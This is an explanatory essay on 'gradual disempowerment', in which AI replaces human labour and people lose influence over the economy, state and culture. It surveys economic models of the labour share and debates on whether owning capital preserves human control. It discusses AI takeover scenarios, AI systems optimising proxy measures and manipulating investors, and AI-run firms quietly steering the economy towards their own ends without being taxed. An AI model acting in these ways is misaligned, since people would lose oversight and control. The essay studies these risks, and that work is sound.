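# How AI could disempower people gradually once human labour loses its value

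## What human disempowerment means and how the argument runs

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, states and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, without a machine revolt or a seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea and gave the fullest statement of it in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well mostly because none of them could run without people. Once AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, institutions lose that reason to serve people, and may keep growing while doing less and less for the humans inside them. The six researchers think this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A conference version, *Position* (2025), appeared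 at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. In October 2026, CBS News covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which reported researchers' view that the time to prepare is now.

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an everyday example. Someone in a rich city can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas keep a long supply chain going. They do it mostly for money, which she has mainly because somebody pays her to work. The same loop of wages and spending runs through the whole economy. In the figures they cite, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and pay for labour about 60%. If AI took over the work at every point in the loop, including hers, wages would stop reaching the people whose spending now steers what firms make. She might still get her coffee if she owned shares or drew a state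 benefit, but the supply chain would no longer depend on her having anything to offer.

### Explicit and implicit influence

Explicit influence is the influence people exercise on purpose, such as by voting, striking, boycotting, suing, or turning down jobs in industries they dislike. Implicit influence is what they have because institutions need their labour, taxes, cooperation or attention to function. For example, a government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated even if none of them asks it to. Spending can be either kind of influence. A shopper who avoids a brand because it treats workers badly is using explicit influence, but a million shoppers who just buy the shoes they like also affect the shoe industry without meaning to. Kulveit and colleagues think most of people's influence over the economy is implicit, and that people underrate it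 because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Explicit influence often depends on implicit influence. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only while the employer cannot replace the strikers. A court judgment against a ministry has effect because clerks, judges and police officers carry it out. So citizens could keep every formal right they have now and still find that using those rights changes less, though how much less is an open question. Laws and habits also protect people whom no employer or tax office needs, such as small children, and the argument holds only if those protections weaken once employers and tax offices need almost nobody.

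### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means that people stay well off, or grow richer, while their share of influence over what happens shrinks. Absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

Kulveit and colleagues describe relative and absolute versions of disempowerment in the economy, the state and culture. In the relative version of the economy, the labour share (the part of output that goes to people for their work) falls towards zero. People live comfortably on investments, redistribution or a basic income, but more and more of a booming economy consists of AI systems building and running things for other AI systems. In the absolute version, those systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people can't afford some necessities even though virtual entertainment costs almost nothing. In the relative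 version of the state, people might have low crime, efficient services and elections that change little. In the absolute version, laws might become too complex for any citizen to follow, and state procedures might bypass human input as a source of error. In culture, people might have more songs and stories than ever but little influence over how culture develops, or, in the absolute version, they might become targets of persuasion they can't recognise.

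Absolute disempowerment is plainly bad, but relative disempowerment is harder to judge. Kulveit and colleagues regard relative disempowerment in the economy as an enormous loss of human potential, but concede that in culture it is not obviously bad in itself. The careers charity 80,000 Hours grants in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* that some versions could look like a utopia of happy people expertly managed by benevolent AI. Davidson (2025) argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to AI that reliably does what people want could be a grave mistake.

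In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count delegation as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost any realistic way of getting their influence back. This holds however much they delegate and however prosperous they remain. Someone who hands her tax return to an accountant has given up no power as long as she can still sack the accountant.

### How it differs from takeover, coup, unemployment and inequality

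Most writing on AI catastrophe concerns a takeover, in which AI systems with aims of their own deceive their makers and then abruptly seize control. In a coup, people use AI to seize power, and a general, a president or a company's leadership ends up in charge. In gradual disempowerment, people lose control without any seizure, and no group of people ends up in charge.

| | A small group of people holds most influence | Hardly any people hold influence |
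|---|---|---|
| Someone seizes power | Coup by people using AI | AI takeover |
| Nobody seizes power | Gradual power concentration | Gradual disempowerment |

Critics object most strongly to the bottom row. Davidson accepts that states may neglect citizens whose labour has no value, but expects a small number of owners, executives and officials to keep their power. On this view, the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to strike a deal with one another. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses influence, although AI does what its operators want, are about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from AI that does not do what they want. The estimate is rough, and Davidson says the notes came from a couple of days' work.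 The objection is still a good one, because Kulveit and colleagues say little about how the last people in power would lose it. The two outcomes in that row might feel much the same to everybody else, but they would need different remedies, because breaking up a small group's power would not help if no group had any.

Disempowerment differs from mass unemployment, though mass unemployment could cause it. In an ordinary slump, millions of people lose their jobs, but firms hire again when demand returns, and governments still have to face unemployed voters at elections. People could also keep their jobs and lose their influence, as when a minister signs whatever an AI system has drafted because nobody in the ministry can judge it. Disempowerment also differs from inequality, which concerns how wealth and power are divided among people. A billionaire who buys a newspaper takes influence from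 other people, but humans as a whole have as much influence as before. Even a perfectly equal society could be thoroughly disempowered if everyone received the same basic income and nobody could change how the economy runs.

### Three hard cases

A comfortable pensioner who does no paid work and lives on savings and a state pension is not disempowered in the sense meant here. She votes, spends and owns things. More importantly, the institutions she relies on still need the nurses, taxpayers and police officers around her, most of whom expect to grow old themselves and would object if the pensions stopped. Her retirement in a society of workers is therefore weak evidence about a society in which everybody has retired, though optimists sometimes offer retirement as a picture of life after work.

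The English landed aristocracy underwent relative disempowerment as a class. Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, points out that landowners entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of them stayed rich. The influence they lost went to other people, so humanity as a whole lost none, and few people now regret the change. The case shows how a group's share of power can shrink while its comforts remain, but it is not gradual disempowerment, which would require the influence to leave human hands altogether.

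Indigenous peoples in North America come closer in outcome. Kulveit and colleagues observe that many Indigenous cultures there are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with artists who blend old and new techniques and stronger ties between tribes, but remain marginal within modern states. That counts as relative disempowerment of a people, and it is good evidence that a culture can flourish without much influence. However, settlers and governments took land by force, and Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, notes that genocide annihilated several of these nations. This history therefore cannot show that gradual change without conquest would have the same result.

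### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument in six steps, paraphrased below with a note on what kind of claim each one is.

1. Economies, governments and other large institutions broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will. *Empirical.* Longer lives and greater wealth support the first half, and history has plenty of confiscations, revoked rights and genocides to support the second.
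2. People keep institutions serving them in two ways, by acting on purpose and by being needed, and being needed matters more than it appears. *Empirical but hard to test*, because every known society has needed its people. States that live on oil revenue come nearest to an exception.
3. If institutions come to need human labour and thought less, both kinds of influence weaken, and what institutions produce may drift away from what people want. *Empirical and conditional.*
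4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do, and so widen the gap. *Empirical.*
5. Institutions affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse. *Empirical.* Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway both government policy and public attitudes. What remains open is whether such links spread harm faster than they correct it.
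6. If institutions drift far enough, especially together, people will end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive, and that would be an existential catastrophe. *Partly empirical, partly a value judgement.* The loss of influence is a forecast. Whether it would be a catastrophe for people who stayed alive and comfortable depends on how much one values human control for its own sake.

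The conclusion also needs two claims that are not listed separately in the six steps. The first is that AI will in fact replace most human work. The steps cover only what follows if it does, and economists' models of falling wages differ on when that would happen. The second is that the disempowerment would be permanent, since an existential catastrophe is permanent by definition. A reader could accept the first five claims and still expect people to recover after a few bad decades.

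Competition gives people a motive to hand control to AI, and 80,000 Hours sketches how this might happen. A financial firm deploys AI trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians win elections with the help of AI advisers, so their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price plummets, because the systems had the better strategy. Officials find that they don't understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. Signs of harm to people might appear only after that, when the systems are optimising for measures of success that no longer match what anyone needs. This is an illustration, not a forecast with evidence behind each step, but it shows how people could lose control without anyone being foolish or malicious.

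### Where the idea came from

The worry is much older than the name. In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a whimper, an advanced successor to human civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything people value. One possible cause was evolution that erodes humanity's potential or even its core values. Bostrom thought this might take a long time, but that near-term choices could determine whether it happens, because the process might be impossible to stop once it had started.

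*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how society could gradually go wrong if researchers fail to align AI systems, meaning to make them do what the people they work for want. Machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, is best suited to goals that people can measure quickly, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. Actual safety and good lives are much harder to measure. In this scenario, as trial-and-error optimisation replaces human judgement, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and advisers manipulate investors with large paper holdings into thinking their money has had an effect. There may be no single moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

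*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a more general contrast, between decisive and accumulative risks. Decisive risks are abrupt, large-scale events, the kind most of the literature describes. Accumulative risks build up from smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs. These harms make a society less resilient until an event, possibly a modest one, triggers an irreversible collapse.

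The 2025 paper differs from these mainly in its account of the cause, which is that institutions stop needing people. Kasirzadeh's account ends in a crash, and Christiano's begins with AI that pursues the wrong things. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power without a crash, and that each AI system might do just what its operator asked (whether that is possible is disputed). They also treat the economy, culture and the state together, and argue that fixing a problem in one can move it to another. For example, if a government supports citizens whose jobs AI has taken, they are protected from the labour market but depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes, which gives the state new power over them.

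Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval well before the technology arrives. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies which gain from replacing workers will spend their growing wealth on shaping law and public opinion, and so weaken the resistance. This mechanism is believable, but they don't estimate its strength, and the outcome depends on whether it is stronger than the opposition it provokes.

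## How human labour could lose its value

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on a forecast that AI will take over most of the work people now do. People often say human labour would then be obsolete, which can mean at least three things. People might earn less. The labour share, meaning the part of total income that goes to workers, might fall whether or not each worker earns less. Or machines might do every job better or more cheaply, so that nobody had a reason to hire a person.

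The argument requires labour's share of income to fall, but pay could still rise. Suppose average pay doubles over some decades while output grows sixtyfold. If labour's share began at 60%, it would end at 2%. Workers would be richer on average, but employers and tax offices would lose little by ignoring them. By contrast, a war that halved both wages and profits would make people poorer, but firms would still need them as much as before.

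A low labour share of income doesn't quite prove that people are dispensable. The economist Imas notes in *What will be scarce?* that farming employs less than 2% of American workers. Americans would still go hungry without farmers. What an input earns reflects the value of having slightly more or less of it, and is a poor guide to the effect of losing all of it. Strictly, then, the argument requires both a low labour share and machines that could replace everyone at once.

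In several models from 2026, pay and the labour share move in opposite directions. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that the labour share that maximises wages in a competitive economy depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that labour's actual share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so more automation should raise wages there while lowering the share. They also estimate that the falling share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

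In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI's effect on workers depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily firms switch between workers and AI when prices change. More AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity is above 1, but lowers pay only if it is above a second, higher threshold. Between the two thresholds, workers receive a smaller share of a larger total income. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) find that total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs need people, even while average pay in the remaining jobs rises.

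Averages also hide large differences between workers. In the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), pay falls for workers whom AI can replace, keeps pace with GDP for workers whose tasks AI barely affects, and grows faster than GDP for workers whom AI makes more productive.

### Restrepo's model

The clearest account of how labour's share could go to zero comes from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*. Restrepo, a Yale economist who has sat on the AI company Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, starts with the idea that people or compute can do any given piece of work:

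X = L + Q/α

Here X is the amount of work done, L is the human labour that goes into it, Q is the compute, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. For physical work, Q also includes the energy machines use. If drafting a contract takes 50 units of compute, 500 units produce ten contracts. In this model, AGI means α is finite for every kind of work. That makes automation possible but not necessarily worthwhile, since α might be enormous. For instance, it might take vast amounts of compute to make up for the lack of a therapist's human touch.

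The other main assumption is that compute grows without limit while the number of people stays fixed. The world's computers could perform about 10^18 operations a second in 2007 and about 10^21 when Restrepo wrote, and one estimate of the long-run ceiling is 10^54. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, moving goods, and doing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows. Examples are crafts, hospitality, perhaps judging and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics. Compute eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If people did half of the bottleneck tasks, that half could not keep expanding with the half done by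 compute, so owners of compute would gain by moving some of it to the tasks people did.

This changes how people and machines combine. Today each makes the other more productive. As Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, points out, hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them. But once compute can do every bottleneck task, an extra worker only frees some compute for other uses. Someone who drafts one contract saves 50 units of compute and is worth as much to the economy as 50 more units would be. People and compute therefore add up instead of multiplying:

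Y = A × (Q + the sum of CEU × H) + N

Y is output, A is output per unit of compute, and H is the number of people with a given skill. CEU stands for compute-equivalent units, the compute needed to replace one of those people at the most computationally demanding work they can do. N is what people add through supplementary work that nobody automates.

By the same reasoning, a worker who saves 50 units of compute earns what 50 units can produce, or A × CEU. If workers cost more than that, employers would use compute instead, and if they cost less, employers would compete for them until the wage rose. Supplementary work that people still do pays less than this limit, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

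The wage therefore stops growing, but compute does not. Suppose that all human work is equal to 100 units of compute, and count output in the amount that one unit produces:

| Machine compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1% |

These shares are upper limits, since people in supplementary work earn less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. Nobody in the table loses a job or takes a pay cut.

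Restrepo concludes that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." If half of all workers stopped working in the scenario in the table's last row, output would fall by only about 0.5%. The same loss of workers would cut output by about a third in a standard textbook economy, where labour and capital multiply each other's effect and labour earns 60% of income.

### Korinek and Suh's race

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach gloomier results about pay. They divide jobs into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading students' faces. In their model, machines need more compute for some tasks than for others. They take over the tasks that need the least compute first, then steadily move on to those that need more. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any one kind limits how much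 the others can contribute.

Automation raises wages by making the whole economy more productive, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. At first the productivity effect is larger and wages rise. Later the crowding effect is larger, and wages fall until labour is no longer scarce and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. The fall can be abrupt. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb until machines can do roughly 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%, even though the other 9% still need a person.

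More capital can offset the crowding, because plentiful machines raise the value of work that only people can do. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, the outcome depends on how fast machines take over the tasks still left to people. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the formulas give three results:

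- Below 9% of the remaining tasks a year, wages rise forever and labour keeps a substantial share.
- Between 9% and 18%, wages rise forever but more slowly than output, so labour's share goes to zero. (The paper prints the limit as one, but its own growth rates imply zero.)
- Above 18%, automation outruns capital and wages collapse.

The middle case fits gradual disempowerment well. If machines took over 13.5% of the remaining tasks each year, pay would grow by 9% a year, far faster than in any rich country today, but labour's share of income would still vanish. The cut-offs are not very reliable because they assume that machines produce half their own value every year before wear and tear, which lets capital grow at 18% a year. If capital grew more slowly, much slower automation would be enough to lower wages.

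Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, and output and wages both grow at about 2%. In the next two, human tasks have a maximum complexity, as they might if the brain's computing power is finite. Machines can do every task within 20 years in one scenario and within five in the other. Wages rise a little, then collapse before full automation, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year. In the faster scenario, the collapse comes after about three years. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains. Wages start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated.

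### Why the models disagree about wages

Restrepo proves that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AGI. Suppose a few of them moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, making as much as they used to. If wages in the AGI economy were lower than that, the move would raise total output, which is impossible in a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently.

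Workers do become poorer in Korinek and Suh's model, even though its fully automated economy is nearly the same as Restrepo's. Output in that economy is Y = A(K + L), the same kind of sum as Restrepo's with capital, K, in place of compute. The models differ largely in their starting points. Restrepo's proof compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute, while Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines already do 61% of tasks and people earn a premium for doing the rest. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, full automation removes what earlier machines had added to workers' pay and returns the wage to its level before any automation, so both results can be true.

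Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) dispute this point in *Discussion*, their published comment on Restrepo's chapter. They argue that workers today would go from partial to full automation, and that it is unclear whether those workers would gain. They add that wages have historically fallen when automation mostly took over workers' most expert tasks. They also doubt that people would keep earning what their work is worth if shareholders in AGI firms gained overwhelming political power.

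Restrepo's own account of the transition partly supports them. If scarce compute limits automation, total wages rise smoothly. If compute is plentiful and automation has to wait for better algorithms, firms automate each task as soon as they can, and wages fluctuate sharply. A group's wages always drop when machines learn the last task that only its members could do.

So neither model settles what would happen to pay. In both, labour's share of income falls towards zero if machines can do all the work that growth depends on, at some finite cost, and multiply faster than people. Korinek and Suh also consider a case in which tasks that only humans can do never run out and automation is slow enough for labour to keep its share.

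### Comparative advantage

Some economists reply that people will always have something to trade. Under David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, two parties gain by trading even if one of them is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because each hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. In the same way, people might keep some jobs that AI systems could do better, because the compute would be worth more when used for other work.

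The principle is sound and helps explain why people keep working in Restrepo's model, but it doesn't protect labour's share of income. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Philip Trammell observes that Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, but collectively earn far less than everybody else. A growing population of machines could likewise leave humanity with a small share of total income, even if people earned more than they would without machines.

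Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee good wages either. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) notes that the principle implies only that both sides gain from trade, not how the terms of trade will change. Horses still have a comparative advantage over people in some tasks, yet the combustion engine destroyed much of their economic value.

### Work that people want people to do

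A better objection is that customers sometimes pay for the human being. A robot could outrun every sprinter and still not count as an Olympic champion. Trammell's Forethought essay includes a small model in which this preference is enough to preserve the value of labour. Machine-made goods can give a person up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one, but each additional good of either kind adds less satisfaction than the one before. When people have one machine-made good and one human-made good, about 9% of spending goes to human work. With five machine-made goods and still one human-made good, the share is 52%, and with ten it is 99%. The share rises because further machine-made goods eventually add almost no satisfaction, so people spend nearly all their money on human work, which is still scarce.

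Trammell nevertheless thinks that the labour share will probably fall towards zero, mainly because machines will make new kinds of goods, not just more of the existing ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, unable to foresee cars and smartphones, could have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. US spending on arts, entertainment and recreation now makes up about 1.1% of GDP, and pay in the sector makes up less than 0.6%. Time also limits demand for human performers, because going to a play means giving up something else. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, even free theatre tickets may go unused.

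Imas is more hopeful, and expects growth in a "relational sector" where customers pay partly for human involvement. Starbucks could automate most of its coffee-making, but it found that cutting staff had been a mistake and is hiring more baristas per store. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people valued a human-made art print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21% more. The industries Imas has in mind, including education, care and hospitality, already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

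Much of this disagreement arises because Imas and Trammell are asking different questions. Imas asks where jobs will go in rich countries and accepts that the labour share may shrink, though not to zero. Both economists cite work by Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer Americans spend more of their money on labour-intensive goods and services. The US labour share still fell as the country grew richer, because new technology lowered it by more than this spending pattern raised it. This supports Trammell's view of the labour share, though half a century of data can't show what people will want when machines make nearly everything.

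Society may also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest, judge or legislator. Korinek and Suh call these nostalgic jobs and show that enough of them could keep wages growing even after AGI. They doubt that all of them would last, since human judges would be hard to defend if machines were demonstrably fairer. Some people who kept their jobs might still have little influence. Korinek expects many doctors and lawyers to become a "human veneer", passing on an AI system's advice because their own judgement would often make it worse.

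Even if people's taste for human company kept the labour share up, workers might have less influence than the same share gives them now. Singers and waiters couldn't stop a power station by going on strike. Thompson and colleagues agree that compute could hardly replace athletes, but note that output can grow without limit as long as machines can do enough of the other work. People in the remaining jobs would still have some influence through their spending and taxes.

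### Tasks that resist automation

People may also stay necessary because machines can't do certain parts of a job. If software does nine steps of a task instantly and the tenth takes a person an hour, that person finishes one task an hour however good the software gets. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such steps weak links and argues that nearly all of them must be automated before economic growth accelerates. The gain from automating a weak link is large because the productivity of machines grows faster than that of people. In preliminary work on the US economy, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that, task by task, the productivity of capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour.

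Doing the weak-link tasks could even help to automate them. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing a task generates the data that later train a machine to do it. When tasks depend heavily on one another, the economy has to keep doing plenty of the tasks that machines are bad at, which generates the data needed to automate them. Workers thus help train the machines that replace them, and wages rise for a time and then stagnate. When tasks can more easily substitute for one another, and what machines learn from one task doesn't help with others, automation can stop partway and wages can rise without limit.

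The last tasks pass from people to machines slowly in either model of the data. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks that people do falls according to a power law. For example, it might halve between the tenth year and the twentieth, then take until the fortieth to halve again. Machines could do these last tasks, but people keep them because compute is worth more elsewhere.

Cost can also delay automation that is already technically possible. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which estimates that, for some tasks computer vision can perform, people will remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. They also warn that compute may not keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. But better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023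 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

All this is good evidence against a sudden collapse of the labour share, but weaker evidence against a gradual one, because most of these obstacles are costs that can fall. Korinek expects that customers' distrust, legal requirements and unwritten know-how will protect jobs for a while, but least where competition is fiercest.

### Land and energy

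Most reassuring results about wages assume that people and machines are the only scarce inputs, but both also need land, energy and raw materials. Korinek suggests that computers, robots and human labour may all become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food. Workers could then afford less food each year, even if they could afford more electronics.

Korinek and Suh model an economy with a fixed supply of minerals that earns a tenth of all income. Even in their business-as-usual case, with endless tasks that only people can do, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after about 25. Capital accumulation had kept wages up, but the fixed supply of minerals slows it while automation continues.

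Restrepo's proof that workers can't lose also fails here, because a zone without AGI would have to bid for land and fuel against an AGI economy that could pay far more. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That is reassuring only to people who own some land. For everyone else, this competition is the most direct way for relative disempowerment to become absolute.

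History gives some reason to expect the shortages to ease. High land prices encouraged builders to put up skyscrapers, and Korinek thinks fusion power, or even machines settling beyond Earth, could relieve shortages later. The effect on workers depends on whether the supply of scarce resources grows faster than the machines' demand for them.

### Acting before the change arrives

People and firms may adjust before machines replace workers, probably by first investing less in skills. The return on training depends on future wages. A course that adds £10,000 a year to someone's pay for 30 years is worth £300,000 before interest. If they expect AI to wipe out that gain after eight years, the course is worth only £80,000 to them, and they may well not enrol. An employer who expects software to do a senior engineer's job in five years has a similar reason not to train juniors, who often cost more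 than they produce at first.

Korinek thinks that skills have already begun to lose value, because early studies found that generative AI helped inexperienced workers more than experienced ones, which made experience worth less. Korinek and Suh point out that the most highly trained workers would lose the most when machines overtook them. Their model treats people's skills as fixed, so nobody in it can respond by training less. If many people did, there would be fewer experts a decade later, and employers would turn to AI partly because they could no longer find human experts. This follows from the incentives, but nobody has yet measured how large the effect would be.

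Workers also help to pay for new machines through their savings, so automation that cut wages too fast could run short of money. Edhan and Hellman work out when this limit disappears. At a point they call "breakaway", owners save enough of their income from machines and AI to pay for further automation without workers' savings. Further automation can strengthen breakaway even when it lowers total output, provided that it moves enough income to owners who reinvest it. Investors who expect wages to shrink may also start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful to them.

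## Whether owning capital would preserve human influence

If machines do nearly all the work, the income still goes to the people who own the machines, at least under present arrangements. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson makes this the main objection to the economic part of the argument. Suppose workers now receive 60 of every 100 units of income and owners receive 40. If labour's share falls to zero and AI systems earn no wages, the owners, who are human, receive all 100. People who live on wages lose a great deal to people who own shares, but all the income still goes to humans.

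AI systems might come to earn wages, but Davidson expects competition to keep those wages low. People would run more copies of a system until each copy earned just enough to rent its own compute, with nothing left to save. If wages stayed higher than that, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. Human owners of capital wouldn't have to understand the new economy, since AI could invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest for clients today. Davidson concludes that wealth would become far more concentrated, but that humans would still own it.

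### Owning, receiving and deciding

Owning an asset, receiving its income and deciding how to use it are different things. A nurse with a workplace pension has a stake in thousands of companies and will live on the proceeds when she retires, but she has probably never voted for a director. A child with a trust fund receives income from property that trustees manage. A chief executive who owns very few shares may still be able to close a factory.

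Claassen (2021), in *Property and Political Power*, argues that only "discretionary property", which owners are free to invest, can give them political power. By that test, a family home or a state pension protects people from poverty but gives them little influence.

Kulveit's reply to Davidson gives a British example of income without control. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the tax office, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early kings had a lot of say over these duties and could spend the money. The tax office still collects in the King's name, but he now has almost no say in what it collects or where the money goes. Kulveit thinks AI-run institutions might collect income in people's names in the same way. A commenter objected that English kings hardly lost power gradually and unnoticed, noting that Charles I was executed, James II was deposed,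 and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. The example shows that a nominal claim to income can carry little control over it, but not that owners would lose control without resisting.

Owners who never attend a meeting would also have some influence through what they buy. Davidson hopes that if people have all the disposable income, the economy will build chips and power stations only to the extent that they help make things people want. This is a good point, because most people now influence the economy by spending. But they would lose this influence if firms reinvested nearly all their profits instead of paying them out, or if anything other than people started to spend.

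### What happened to the landowners

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge tests the objection that owning capital would preserve human influence against the decline of the landed aristocracy, which held most of the capital when the industrial revolution began. Landowners could afford the large investments that canals, railways and factories needed, yet within 100 to 200 years they had at most a minor role. In many countries, this happened without violence.

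Millidge first points to differences between forms of capital. Factories returned more than farmland and could expand much faster, so industrialists who had started with a small loan could overtake families with large estates. Landowners could in principle have bought a share of everything, as index funds try to do today, but most of the growth came from new firms. Many of these firms grew by reinvesting their own profits and needed little outside money, and even now nobody can buy a share of every start-up in Silicon Valley.

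Landowners also couldn't capture the full value of the land they rented to mill owners. They could set a farmer's rent to take nearly all the surplus because they knew roughly what a field would yield. But they didn't know what a cotton mill would earn, and they competed with one another for tenants, so the mill owner paid something like the market rent and kept the rest.

Small losses of this kind compound. If 1% of new wealth goes to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners actually keep less than half of new value. If they kept exactly half, their share would fall to about 6% after four rounds.

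Millidge notes that the industrialists also had a strong bargaining position because few people knew how to run a factory, while many landowners had sites to let. AI systems could play the same role only if they could keep what they earned.

Some landowners also kept a lot of land. *The Oligarchs Charter*, in La Vie des idées, cites a 2019 analysis by Guy Shrubsole, which found that less than 1% of the English population still owns over half of the country's land. Companies, oligarchs and bankers own about as much land as the aristocracy and gentry do. So landed families could keep their land and still lose power, because land had become a much smaller part of the economy. This is good evidence that owning the old kind of capital doesn't preserve influence, but little evidence about whether buying the new kind in time would.

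### Whether AI systems could own anything

Millidge's newcomers are AI systems that build up their own money. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay pointed out that the existing system recognises no property rights for AI. Millidge concedes that companies have little direct incentive to build independent agents when obedient ones are more useful. Davidson adds that competition doesn't require AI systems to own property, because an owner can let them make as much money as possible unsupervised and still keep the money.

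People might deliberately change the law to let AIs own property. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AI agents ownership of themselves and the right to make contracts, an idea from *AI Rights for Human Safety*. When a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything, a reply on behalf of *AI Rights for Human Safety* was that this depends largely on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. That isn't very reassuring, since people can keep a comparative advantage and still receive a small and shrinking share of income.

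Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might also end up owning themselves in practice before any law allows it. For instance, a company could hold property while an AI system makes all its real decisions.

AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, describes a more orderly scenario. In it, AI systems do basically all the work by about 2100, after some decades of having to work with people under the same property rules. People live on the proceeds of land and companies. AI systems with savings would have their own reasons to want stable property law, which might protect human owners too. But people's share of wealth would still shrink if AI systems saved more than people did.

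Davidson's prediction that competition would push AI wages down to subsistence implies that AI systems couldn't save. In the discussion below Davidson's notes, a critic replied that the same reasoning would mean companies could never grow, since competition should push their revenue down to their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than their costs, invest the surplus and gain lasting advantages from their size. Davidson accepted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to subsistence, though they might come close.

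The critic also doubted that taxes would work well, because an AI system's consumption can look like a business expense. If an AI-run company builds a data centre, a tax inspector may be unable to tell whether it will serve customers or just run more copies of the company's own AI. Davidson agreed that AI systems could shift the economy towards what they prefer in this way without being taxed, even if nobody paid them a wage. This is probably the most serious gap in the objection, because it could happen without any change in the law.

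### An illustration of dilution

The assets that people direct closely could become a small part of the economy even if AI systems owned nothing. In a hypothetical example, people closely direct 90% of all assets at the start, and AI systems run the other 10% with little human involvement. The first group grows by 5% a year and the second by 15%.

| Year | Closely directed by people | Run mostly by AI | First group's share |
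|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 147 | 40 | 78% |
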